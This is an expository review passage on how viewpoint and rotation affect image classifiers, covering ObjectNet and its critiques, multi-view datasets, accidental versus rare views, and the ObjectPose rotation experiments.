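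### Comparing brain areas with network layers

A brain area and a network layer have no obvious one-to-one match between neurons and artificial units. To get around this, researchers often compare how each of them responds to pairs of images. They record the response to every image as a list of numbers and calculate the dissimilarity of two responses as

D(j, k) = 1 − correlation(response to image j, response to image k)

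The results for all pairs form a representational dissimilarity matrix. The layer's score is the correlation between its matrix and the brain area's. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, the noise ceiling, by measuring how closely results from one half of the recorded neurons match those from the other half.

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* to compare AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with Freiwald and Tsao's recordings. ML and MF were most similar to AlexNet's last convolutional layers. AL was most similar to the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from the whole image, and AM was most similar to the fully connected layers in general.

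The researchers also measured mirror symmetry directly, using nine views of each of 225 objects. They correlated each layer's dissimilarity matrix with a copy in which the left and right views were swapped. A high score means the layer distinguishes between views but responds similarly to mirror-image views. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the score was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

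Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Many objects have matching left and right halves and usually appear upright, so a mirrored photograph of a car is still an ordinary photograph of a car. Training on such objects makes the convolutional layers approximately equivariant to mirroring. If g flips an image or a feature map from left to right, then f(gx) ≈ g f(x). The next layer combines features from across the whole image. If h is an operation that ignores where features are, such as an average over all positions, then

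h(f(gx)) ≈ h(g f(x)) = h(f(x))

The result is nearly the same for an image and its mirror image, but it can differ between a profile and a front view.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks on photographs of house numbers. One network learned to give a digit and its mirror image the same label, and it developed mirror-symmetric responses to faces. Another network was trained on the same pictures but with separate labels for mirrored digits, and its responses to faces showed little mirror symmetry. The labels therefore caused the difference, and their effect carried over from digits to faces. Such transfer is plausible because a mirror flip, unlike a rotation in depth, can be computed from the image alone.

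This is good evidence about how the networks develop mirror symmetry, but it doesn't establish that brains develop it in the same way. Farzmahdi and colleagues point out that other models go straight from view-specific to view-invariant responses, so the mirror-symmetric stage isn't necessary. A vision transformer they tested didn't develop this stage.

High similarity scores are also weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because very different models can achieve them. Storrs and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*. In Ratan Murty and Arun's 2015 experiment, simply stretching one view to the width of the other predicted late IT responses about as well as HMAX, a multilayer model of the visual cortex (correlations of 0.38 and 0.35, respectively). *Invariant visual object recognition* (2015) makes a related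 objection to models that rely on a powerful decoder to identify objects from their outputs. The invariance may come from the decoder, whereas some individual IT neurons are already invariant.

A score also depends on which images the researchers chose. Farzmahdi and colleagues compared AlexNet with neurons in monkeys' face patches using upright heads turned only to the left or right, with none upside down or lying on their side. In separate tests, AlexNet's features were most stable when an image was mirrored from left to right, less stable when it was flipped upside down, and least stable when it was rotated by 90 degrees.

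## Datasets with controlled or labeled viewpoints

Measuring how much rotation impairs a classifier requires pictures of objects in unusual orientations, which are rare in ordinary photo collections. Most large collections come from websites such as Flickr, where people post pictures they want others to see. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argued in *ObjectNet* (2019) that collections built this way leave out many of the rotations, backgrounds and lighting conditions that occur in real life.

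A test on such photographs can hide a weakness. If 95% of chair photographs show the chair upright, a classifier that recognizes 90% of upright chairs and 30% of overturned ones scores 87% overall. A classifier that recognizes 90% of both scores only three points higher, although it is 60 points better on overturned chairs.

Scoring the unusual views separately only partly solves the problem, because those photographs differ in other ways too. An overturned bus is more likely to be in a ditch than at a bus stop, so a classifier that relies on the background may fail because of the ditch rather than the bus's pose. Viewpoint also depends on class. People photograph pens at every angle but refrigerators almost always upright, so accuracy on unusual views partly reflects which objects appear in them.

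### Instructing, filming and rendering

Researchers obtain a wider range of views mainly by instructing photographers to pose objects, filming around objects, or rendering three-dimensional models.

Instructing people to photograph objects in specific poses produces real photographs of poses that hardly anyone would otherwise capture. However, people only approximate the requested angle, and they can't turn over large, heavy objects such as refrigerators.

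Filming around an object captures it from many viewpoints. Software can calculate the camera's position in each frame by matching points across frames. But the object usually stays in the same resting pose, so a video of a kettle on a table won't show the kettle upside down. The background also changes as the camera moves.

Rendering gives exact control over the object, camera, light and background, but the images are less realistic. Barbu and colleagues considered simulated images much easier for classifiers than real ones. Success on renderings may also not carry over to real images. Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) report in *Every9D-22M* that pose-estimation models trained mostly on renderings handle the noise, blur and partly hidden objects in real images poorly.

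### How ObjectNet works

ObjectNet is the best-known dataset whose photographers were told which viewpoint to use. Barbu and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. Each assignment specified a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera direction (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and object rotation (one of 50). An animation showed a box turning into the required pose, with its faces labeled to match sides of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The worker then lined up the real object with a box on the phone's screen. Workers could get within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation. They saw no example photographs, because examples might have steered them toward particular kinds of chair.

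The researchers received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. The discarded images included photographs of screens, which workers had submitted when they didn't have the object. The final set covers 313 classes of household objects. Of these, 113 are also ImageNet classes, so researchers can test ImageNet classifiers on them without further training.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its license forbids using the images to adjust a model. Each image has a one-pixel red border to help researchers find copies in training data. Testers must remove the border before running a model on the images.

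Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L. On the classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap remained. In a small pilot study, seven people listed the objects in each scene with about 95% accuracy.

To test whether the classifiers only needed to adapt to a new style of photograph, the researchers made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a convolutional network, on some of the images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight training images per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. So ObjectNet's difficulty was not just a matter of style,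 and the features from the network's earlier layers were probably part of the problem.

### Borji's objection

In *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, Borji (2020) objected that Barbu and colleagues had run classifiers on whole scenes instead of single objects. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas a mug in ObjectNet may share the picture with a table and a keyboard. If the classifier outputs "keyboard", that answer is scored as wrong even though the picture contains one. Barbu and colleagues had described their objects as centered and rarely hidden, with many of the backgrounds fairly uncluttered. Borji thought ObjectNet was more cluttered than ImageNet, but he hadn't measured this.

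Borji drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and gave classifiers only the contents of the boxes. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole images. When Borji ran both versions with his own code, the gain was 20 to 30 points. His whole-image scores were lower than Barbu's, possibly because he didn't combine a classifier's answers to several altered copies of each image. The gain was especially large for bananas, where accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

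Cropping therefore recovers a substantial part of the loss. But in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a fuller version of the analysis, Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best original result. He also found some wrong labels and many images he considered hard for people.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) tested people on cropped images from both datasets. Participants saw an image for 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds and then chose one of 50 names. In the laboratory, 12 participants were nearly 100% accurate when they had 10 seconds to look. In a much larger online experiment, people did about equally well on ObjectNet and ImageNet, and the two datasets had a similar mix of easy and hard images. The gap that remains after cropping therefore can't be explained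 by ObjectNet's images being harder for everyone.

### Later scores

Models trained on images with text have scored far higher on ObjectNet than the classifiers of 2012 to 2018. *CoCa* (2022), which introduced a model trained both to match images with text and to write captions, reports 82.7%. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% for its largest model. That was still the highest score in a comparison in *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose own largest model scored 87.0%.

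| Model | Year | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 2025 | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest model | 2025 | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| MoE-ViE, largest model | 2026 | 87.0% | 85.1% |

These are all zero-shot scores. The newest models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't prove the old gap has closed. Barbu and colleagues compared the same 113 classes in both datasets, whereas the standard ImageNet score covers 1,000. If testers give a zero-shot model only the names of the shared classes, it also has fewer wrong answers to choose from than the older classifiers had.

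Even so, the rise from 29% for ResNet-152 to 88% is too large to dismiss, so the 2019 result is a poor guide to current models. The scores don't measure how much of the improvement comes from better handling of rotation.

### Why ObjectNet doesn't give a rotation score

Average accuracy on a test that varies both pose and background is not enough to tell whether a model has trouble with rotation. For example, a test might contain equal numbers of upright and turned objects, with half of each on plain backgrounds and half in clutter. A model that scores 90% on upright objects and 50% on turned ones, whatever the background, would average 70%. A model that scores 90% on plain backgrounds and 50% in clutter, whatever the pose, would get the same average.

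ObjectNet has the same ambiguity because it varies rotation, camera direction and background together. For example, further training that included 22 million captioned videos raised the ObjectNet score of Perception Encoder's largest model from 87.1% to 88.2%, but raised its ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. Videos often show objects from several sides, so the model may have become better at handling unusual views, but it may equally have improved on clutter or ordinary rooms.

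Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects using each image's labels. Between the best and worst settings, ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points for rotation and 15 points each for background and camera direction. However, they ranked the settings within each class before averaging across classes, which produces a gap even if the settings make no difference, because some settings score higher by chance. With about 40 images per class in each type of room, and accuracy as low as ResNet-152's, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points. Most of the apparent effect of background could therefore be noise.

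Each class also has only about 160 images, too few to study the 600 combinations of four rooms, three camera directions and 50 rotations. Rotation and camera direction can have the same effect on the picture. For example, a chair lying on its back and photographed from above shows the same surfaces as an upright chair photographed from the front.

Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that randomization didn't fully separate pose from class in the final images either, because some objects are easier than others to hold or prop up at odd angles. Some objects are also more likely to appear in someone's hand.

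Clutter and rotation may interact. Borji (2021) trained networks on whole photographs, on rectangular crops around objects, or on objects cut out from their backgrounds. The network trained on cutouts was the most robust to in-plane rotation, and the one trained on whole photographs was the least robust. If removing the background changes how much rotation lowers accuracy, no single number can describe the effect of rotation in every setting.

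### Other datasets

Several other datasets provide labeled views, though researchers built many of them for 3D reconstruction or pose estimation rather than testing classifiers. In *Common Objects in 3D*, Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) introduced CO3D, a large collection of videos filmed around everyday objects. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) compare CO3D with MVImgNet, another video collection, and with the rendered views in Amazon-Berkeley Objects, and judge that none of the three covers the whole sphere of viewpoints.

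| Dataset | Contents | What is controlled | What is annotated | Which viewpoints are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D | 1.5 million frames of nearly 19,000 objects in 50 categories | The object, which stays the same while the camera moves | Category, camera pose, 3D points | Parts of the sphere, especially undersides |
| MVImgNet | 6.5 million frames of 219,000 objects in 238 categories | The object, as in CO3D | Category, camera pose | Parts of the sphere, with only about 30 views per object |
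| Amazon-Berkeley Objects (renderings) | 238,000 images of 7,900 products in 63 categories | Object, camera and scene | Category, exact camera pose | Parts of the sphere, with 30 views per object |
| PASCAL3D+ | 12,000 photographs in 12 categories | Nothing | Category, orientation | Most views from far above or below |
| ImageNet3D | 86,000 photographs in 200 categories | Nothing | Category, orientation | Most views from far above or below |
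| OOD-CV | Photographs in 10 categories | The type of change from the training images, such as pose, shape, texture, context or weather | Category, orientation, type of change | Poses too rare to turn up in existing photographs |
| PUG | Images rendered with a video-game engine | Object, camera, background and other factors | The exact settings | Angles outside the chosen list |

OOD-CV and PUG come closest to isolating pose. OOD-CV groups its test photographs by the main way they differ from the training images, so researchers can report a separate score for unusual poses. But a photograph chosen for its pose can still differ in other ways. In PUG's ImageNet set, the designers could rotate an object or the camera without changing anything else, which isn't possible with existing photographs.

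ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+ consist of rendered views selected because they make classifiers fail. iLab-2M and Biased-Cars let researchers choose which combinations of category and viewpoint a network is trained on.

Reusing a dataset for a new purpose can introduce errors. When Abbas and Deny tested ImageNet classifiers on ten CO3D categories, they first had to remove some objects. CO3D's "bench" category, for instance, includes sofas, but ImageNet's includes only park benches. If they had left the sofas in, a classifier that correctly answered "sofa" would have appeared to make an error because of the viewpoint.

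### Where the angle labels come from

People labeled PASCAL3D+ and ImageNet3D by fitting a three-dimensional model to each photograph by hand. Sommer and colleagues point out that the model may not match the real object's shape, so a fit can look right in the picture even when the angle in space is wrong. The viewpoints in both datasets also cluster sharply around the object's horizontal plane, where photographers usually stand.

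Videos provide more reliable geometry. Software can work out how the camera moved around a kettle, but the camera's path doesn't show which side is the front. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (2025), a newer collection of videos filmed all the way around objects, aligns its scenes to a horizontal ground plane. This doesn't necessarily identify the top of an object, since a kettle may be lying on its side.

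Sommer and colleagues added these missing labels to 114,000 of the videos. They grouped similar objects, marked the orientation of about 1,000 reference objects by hand, and used software to align every other object with a reference. People then checked each result from three directions. The labeled images cover the sphere of viewpoints almost evenly, with slightly more views from the front and a little above, partly because some objects, such as books, were lying down when people filmed them.

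The researchers trained the same pose-estimation network on different datasets to find out how much coverage matters. Trained on ImageNet3D, it estimated orientation to within 30 degrees for 58.6% of ImageNet3D's test images but only 10.2% of the images in the new test set. Some of the errors involved symmetrical objects, for which several answers are equally good. Accepting all the equivalent answers raised the scores to 64.2% and 28.0%, still a large gap. The two test sets differ in more than viewpoint, and the task was to report orientation, not to name objects. But the result shows that even a network trained to estimate viewpoint can do much worse on other images than on conventional photographs.

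### What a clean test needs

To measure the effect of rotation alone, a test should show the same object upright and rotated, with the same lighting and background, and compare a model's accuracy on the two. Without upright images, the test can't distinguish a model that has never learned to recognize French presses from one that fails only when they are upside down. Ollikka and colleagues included both upright and rotated images in their experiment, although they chose the rotated ones partly according to whether a particular network had recognized them.

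The angle labels must also be accurate enough for their intended use. ObjectNet's error of about 20 degrees matters little for telling upright objects from upside-down ones, but it would blur a curve of recognition accuracy measured every 10 degrees. When Sommer and colleagues had two people check the labels of 125 training objects, 85.6% were accurate to within 15 degrees and 92.8% to within 30. Most of the larger errors involved objects whose orientation is ambiguous, such as a switched-off smartphone that looks the same upside down.

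People should take the same test as the models, because some views hide what an object is from everyone, and a model shouldn't lose credit for failing on those. Barbu and colleagues' pilot doesn't quite do this, since its participants listed everything in a scene, which is a different task from giving one label. The images they consistently got wrong were mostly unusual examples of a class or views that hid the object's shape.

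Finally, the test material must stay out of the training data, which is increasingly hard to ensure when models learn from billions of images. CoCa's developers removed 3.6 million training images that closely resembled their test images, but searching for near-duplicates may miss other views of the same object. For example, Ruan and colleagues built the MVCap training set partly from MVImgNet's videos. Even an unused frame from one of those videos may show an object that a model trained on MVCap has already seen.

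## Rare views and uninformative views

A classifier can fail on an unusual view, such as a kettle photographed upside down, because such views are rare in its training data, even though the picture shows enough to identify the object. It can also fail because the picture doesn't show enough. A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin strip, and more training can't reveal the painted side. Only the first kind of failure is due to a weakness in the classifier.

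### Accidental viewpoints

An accidental viewpoint is one that lines up with an object in a way that hides its three-dimensional structure. Weinshall, Werman and Tishby (1994), in *Stability and Likelihood of Views of Three Dimensional Objects*, give the example of a water bottle photographed end-on, which looks like a bagel or a plate. They measured a view's stability by how much the image changes when the camera moves slightly, and its likelihood by how many viewpoints produce nearly the same image. In their simulations, the most stable view of an object was also the most likely. They called it the flattest view, roughly the one in which the object spreads widely across the picture and has little depth.

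A painting illustrates this well. Suppose it is 100 cm wide and 3 cm thick, and let θ be the angle between the line of sight and the painted surface. Ignoring perspective, its apparent width in centimeters is

width = 100 sin θ + 3 cos θ

Seen from the front (θ = 90 degrees), the painting appears 100 cm wide, and turning it by 5 degrees changes that width by about 0.1%. Seen edge-on, it appears 3 cm wide, and the same 5-degree turn makes it appear almost four times as wide and brings the painted surface into view.

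Freeman (1993), in *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, worked out how an ideal observer should treat such coincidences. The probability of an interpretation is proportional to a product of three terms:

(fit to the image) × (prior probability) × (generic view term)

The last term is small when the interpretation would produce the observed image only from a narrow range of viewpoints or lighting directions. Suppose the image shows a strip no more than 5 cm wide. The painting looks that narrow for only about 4.6 degrees of a full turn, while a square post 3 cm thick looks that narrow from every angle. If posts and paintings are equally common and all angles are equally likely, the strip is about 80 times more likely to be a post. An ideal observer shown the painting at one of these narrow angles would therefore answer "post" and be wrong. In a warehouse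 with 80 paintings for every post, the odds would be about even.

### The instability score

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for unstable views in the features of nine networks. Their instability score for a view v is the average distance between its features and those of nearby views of the same object:

instability(v) = (1/n) Σ d(f(v), f(u))

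The sum runs over the n views u within a fixed distance of v, f gives the network's features, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). If a view has two neighbors, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, its score is 0.10.

The researchers used CO3D's videos and 590,400 images from Amazon-Berkeley Objects, which show 8,200 products at 5-degree steps around a full circle. For each network and dataset, they counted the views with the top 3% of scores as unstable. They then kept only the most unstable view in each neighborhood, to avoid near-duplicates.

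The researchers split the unstable views into two groups using k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest group center, recomputes the centers, and repeats until they settle. In samples of CLIP's unstable views, one group consisted largely of accidental views and the other of uncommon ones, which they called out-of-distribution (called "rare" below). The accidental views were packed more tightly, perhaps because objects that appear as a line or a flat shape look alike. For every network, the researchers therefore labeled the more compact group accidental and the looser group out-of-distribution.

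### Results for nine networks

On Amazon-Berkeley Objects, the correct category was among CLIP's top five zero-shot predictions for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare views and 3.0% of accidental views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues chose top-5 accuracy because some of the product categories overlap. On CO3D, whose categories are more distinct, CLIP's top-1 accuracy was 78.6% for stable views, 68.5% for rare views and 48.4% for accidental views.

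Most of the other networks can't label images without further training, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's features and tested it on new objects. These are the results for Amazon-Berkeley Objects:

| Network | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| DeiT III | 91.4% | 73.0% | 63.8% |
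| DINO | 92.4% | 78.4% | 69.4% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| DreamSim | 98.0% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| MAE | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.9% |
| Vision transformer trained with SAM, an optimization method | 91.8% | 75.5% | 63.8% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% |

Every network did worst on accidental views, but CLIP with a trained classifier still scored 63.2% on them, compared with 3.0% in the zero-shot test. No classifier could have named so many of the objects if these views hid everything useful, so the zero-shot score greatly understates how much the images show. The trained classifier may have learned that a thin strip in this catalog is usually wall art. It may also have used details such as the material of a frame.

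The researchers also measured how much the networks agreed. For each pair of networks, they divided the number of views that both put in a category by the number that at least one put there. The average overlap was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. If two networks each flag 100 views, they share about 68 at an overlap of 0.52 and about 21 at an overlap of 0.12. Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain that accidental views depend on the object's geometry and the camera angle, which are the same for every network, whereas rare views also depend on each network's training data and design.

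This explanation is sensible, and the difference is large. But an overlap of 0.12 is still well above chance, since two networks that each flagged a random 3% of views would overlap by only about 0.015. The overlap of 0.99 for stable views is less impressive than it looks, because the same random flagging would produce 0.94.

Stable Fast 3D, a program built on these features that reconstructs an object's shape from one image, often produced collapsed or distorted shapes from accidental views. This is weaker evidence about the effect of viewpoint, because *GIQ* (2025) found that such programs consistently failed to capture basic geometry from single images of polyhedra.

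### Problems with the method

The percentile threshold classifies 3% of views as unstable for every network, so this share can't show which network is most stable. The networks in the table also weren't all tested on the same rare and accidental images. A later paper, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), ranked models by how well their features identified the parts of an object across viewpoints. DINOv3 came first, CLIP was generally third, and SigLIP2 did substantially worse.

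The threshold also makes another 2024 result harder to interpret. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a single view's features whether the view was unstable, and the classifiers were 82% to 97% accurate on Amazon-Berkeley Objects. If 97% of the test views were stable, always answering "stable" would have been at least as accurate. The result is informative only if much more than 3% of the test views were unstable.

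The researchers named the two groups by visual inspection. They didn't count how often the supposedly rare views occur in any network's training data, so their rarity is an inference. In CO3D, the groups also included images with problems unrelated to pose. The accidental group included objects that were briefly blocked from view, and the rare group included blurred frames as well as upside-down objects.

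One person checked the labels by sorting views from Amazon-Berkeley Objects until there were 1,000 accidental and 1,000 non-accidental ones. The networks' accidental groups matched this person's labels 78.3% of the time on average, from 68.8% for CLIP to 88.2% for DINO. When the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, agreement rose to 89.8%. The clustering must have put many views that the annotator considered accidental into the rare group, which makes the low agreement on rare views harder to interpret. With only one annotator, it's also impossible to tell how often two people would disagree.

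A more basic problem is that a large change in features may be correct. When the edge-on painting turns by 5 degrees and the picture comes into view, features that represent what is visible should change a lot. The score can't distinguish this from an unjustified change, such as a chair's features shifting sharply when its visible surfaces have barely changed.

People are also more sensitive to rotation at some views than at others. Stewart, Fleming and Schütz (2024), in *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special*, showed people two views of an object for half a second and asked whether they were the same. For 32 of 34 objects, people were better at detecting a 5-degree rotation from the front or back than from an oblique view. A model based on how far points on the object move in the image predicted this advantage. People can notice that a view has changed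 and still recognize the object. A better test of a network would therefore compare how much its features change with how much the visible surfaces change, and separately check whether it still names the object correctly.

### Hard cases

The edge-on painting is a clear accidental view, but other cases are less certain. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's features, described a mattress seen from the front as a computer. Michalkiewicz and colleagues consider this a rare view and suggest that the training data contained many more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle. Their explanation is plausible, but a plain slab photographed without a background gives little indication of its size, and a person might hesitate too. If people could name the mattress, the model is at fault; otherwise the view is uninformative, whatever the training data contained.

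The hammerhead shark doesn't fit neatly into either group. Abbas and Deny found that the best network they tested mistook it for another kind of shark when its head was out of sight, and they were sure a person would too. The rest of the body can be in plain view, and the head may stay hidden when the camera moves a little, so the view could be stable and still not show which kind of shark it is. The same view is enough to identify the animal as a shark, so whether a view is informative depends on how specific the answer has to be.

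The same network also made mistakes that are much harder to excuse. It mistook a tank for a shield, a bicycle for a unicycle and a cannon for a harp, in poses where Abbas and Deny thought people would recognize the object. For both these mistakes and the more excusable ones, they relied on their own judgment of what people would see.

### Human accuracy as the ceiling

The best way to settle such cases is to have people name the objects in the same images. If people recognize 70% of the objects and a model recognizes 60%, the model's shortfall is 10 points, because it should be measured against human performance instead of a perfect score.

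The images have to be identical, because the same viewpoint can be informative in one picture and not in another. In *General lighting can overcome accidental viewing*, Bülthoff, Breidt and colleagues (2023) showed 17 people a tetrahedron from directly above, so that it looked like two triangles side by side. Without a shadow, people sometimes saw it as flat and sometimes as solid. When it cast a shadow on the background, they saw it as solid far more often, although the image of the object was the same. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* reports that unusual views reduced people's accuracy less when the surrounding scene suited the object.

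People also need enough time to recognize the objects. Many of the images that Ollikka and colleagues found difficult for people at 40 milliseconds showed an object with one end pointing at the viewer, such as a corkscrew or a violin, or hid a telling detail, such as a watch face. With unlimited time, people chose the right name for nearly all the rotated objects, so these views were difficult but not uninformative. Testing people only at 40 milliseconds would have underestimated how many of the images could be recognized. At that speed, most people even failed on some images that all the networks got right, such as a jellyfish that could pass for a lampshade.

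However, the two-choice format may overestimate how recognizable the objects are. Someone who can't make out an object may recognize it after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick" and considering which fits. Ollikka and colleagues note that classifiers with a fixed list of labels can't reconsider an image in this way. A high human score shows that the image is enough to choose between two names, but not necessarily to name the object unaided.

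An ideal observer would, in theory, provide a better ceiling than people. In *The viewpoint complexity of an object-recognition task*, Tjan and Legge (1998) simulated one that compares a noisy image with every possible view of every object in the task and picks the most probable object. Without noise, it would make mistakes only if different objects could produce identical images. They used it to estimate how many views of each object a task requires, and found that this number broadly matched the strength of viewpoint effects on people in published experiments. Part of the effect of viewpoint therefore comes from the objects and the task, not from the observer.

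People fall well short of this ideal. In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing and Detecting Low-pass Filtered Objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) cite an earlier finding that human efficiency at recognizing objects was below 10%, meaning that people failed to use much of the information in the images. A model could therefore legitimately beat people on views they find hopeless. But an ideal observer needs a complete list of the possible objects and their views, which nobody has for everyday photographs. Human accuracy is the right ceiling for judging whether a model falls short of human vision, even though the images allow higher accuracy.

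### Recognizing an inadequate view

When a view is uninformative, the best response is to say so or look from somewhere else. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about the sizes and positions of objects in computer-generated rooms. In some images, perspective made the smaller of two objects look larger, or made objects of equal size look different. When asked directly which of five views would best settle the question, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time.

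In a harder version, GPT-5.4 saw only the misleading view at first. It could succeed by either answering correctly or saying that it couldn't tell and then choosing a better view. It did so 28.5% of the time, slightly less than the 30% expected from random answers. These questions were about size, not naming objects, and some of the misleading images may have contained enough perspective cues to work out the answer. In a separate test, adding a depth map of the same view raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, while adding a second viewpoint raised it to 51%.

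## How accuracy changes with the axis and angle of rotation

In 2022, Abbas and Deny made the most systematic measurement of how rotation affects image classifiers, testing 38 networks on a set of rendered images called ObjectPose. In each series of images, the object turns while the lights and background stay the same. The networks' top-1 accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower for turned objects than for upright ones, with losses ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

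### How ObjectPose works

Abbas and Deny started with about 30 three-dimensional models of objects from ImageNet categories. They kept the 17 that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, recognized more than 90% of the time when the object was within 10 degrees of upright. These included a forklift, an airliner, a park bench and a cannon. This selection makes it unlikely that a failure on a rotated object comes from a badly made 3D model. It also left more room for accuracy to fall, since ResNet-50 averaged 93% on the upright images, compared with 76.1% on ImageNet.

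Each of the 17 objects made three full rotations, each about a single axis in steps of 2 degrees. Each rotation was shown against a plain gray background and two photographs of a suitable setting, such as a road for the garbage truck. This gives 17 × 3 × 3 × 180 = 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline, which leaves 25,857 unusual poses.

The study used many images of only 17 objects. One jeep represented all jeeps, and neighboring images were nearly identical, so a different set of 17 object models might have given a noticeably different average. Abbas and Deny also had no human scores for comparison. Some errors were unavoidable, because a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. Ollikka and colleagues later tested people and networks on the same rotated objects.

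### Angle and axis

Accuracy fell as the objects turned away from upright and was lowest at about 90 degrees, not when they were upside down. A plausible explanation is that some rotations hide more of an object's useful features than others. For example, a truck seen from the side shows only its roof or underside after a 90-degree roll, but a full side again after a half turn. Accuracy was therefore probably lowest near 90 degrees because the views were uninformative as well as unfamiliar.

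Abbas and Deny also rotated the objects in-plane, which keeps everything in the upright image visible. Most networks did only slightly better than they had on the out-of-plane rotations, so hidden surfaces can't account for most of the loss in accuracy.

The two conditions may overlap, because rolling an object that faces the camera is close to an in-plane rotation. Any such cases would make the difference between the conditions look smaller than it is. The difference was clearer for the best networks, which handled in-plane rotation better than out-of-plane rotation across the full range of angles.

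### Effects of the background

In the in-plane test, the object rotated while the background stayed upright. Abbas and Deny also rotated the whole picture, including the background. The weaker networks did better with the upright background, and the best networks did better with the rotated one.

Abbas and Deny also tested the effect of the background. When they rotated only the background and left the object upright, the weaker networks lost accuracy and the best ones were unaffected. When they replaced the natural backgrounds with gray, most networks did worse on rotated objects, but the best ones improved. They conclude that the weaker networks use an upright background, such as a road beneath a truck, to help identify the object, whereas the mismatch between an upright road and an overturned truck lowers the accuracy of the best ones.

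Natural backgrounds make networks harder to compare. A weak network can identify an overturned truck partly by recognizing the road, so its score overstates how well it recognizes the truck itself.

### Combining rotation with other changes

When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once, accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than when they turned them about one axis. Any sequence of rotations is equivalent to a single rotation about some axis, so using all three axes puts the objects in a wider range of strange poses but doesn't really combine separate difficulties.

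The researchers also varied the objects' size by moving them away from the camera until the researchers could barely recognize them. Accuracy on smaller upright objects fell severely for most networks and slightly for the best. When both rotation and size were random, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for upright objects at normal size, and even the best network reached only 75%.

A simple formula predicted most networks' scores on the combined test well:

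P(correct when rotated and smaller) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when smaller)

If a network recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 70% of smaller ones, the formula predicts that it will recognize 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of objects that are both rotated and smaller. This assumes the two kinds of error are independent, so that failing on a small forklift makes a network no more or less likely to fail on an overturned one. Accuracy would be 70% if the two kinds of error overlapped as much as possible, and 50% if no object caused both.

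Accuracy in this example must fall between 50% and 70%, so a result near 56% would be only moderate evidence of independence. The formula also counts some errors twice, because a network that can't recognize an object even when it is upright and large will fail both separate tests. If the network is 90% accurate on such easy images, dividing by 0.9 to correct for this would raise the prediction to 62%.

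If the formula holds for more than two changes, a network that is 90% accurate under each of five separate changes would be only 59% accurate under all five together. Abbas and Deny warned in general terms that small weaknesses add up in this way. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) later studied other kinds of change in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They compared 26 training methods on eight datasets and found that several simultaneous differences between training and test images usually hurt performance more than a single difference did.

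### Which networks lost the least

The size of the training set mattered much more than the type of network or the training objective. Networks trained only on the standard version of ImageNet did poorly, those pretrained on a larger version with 14 million images did better, and the best were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. Convolutional networks and vision transformers lost similar amounts of accuracy, as did networks trained with and without labels.

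Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 lost the least accuracy, 14.5 points. It was trained on ImageNet and 300 million images labeled by an earlier network. EfficientNet-B7, about one-seventh the size, was trained on the same images in the same way but did no better than many networks trained on 14 million, so a network needs enough capacity to benefit from more data. The SWAG networks didn't beat EfficientNet-L2 even though they were pretrained on far more images, 3.6 billion Instagram photographs.

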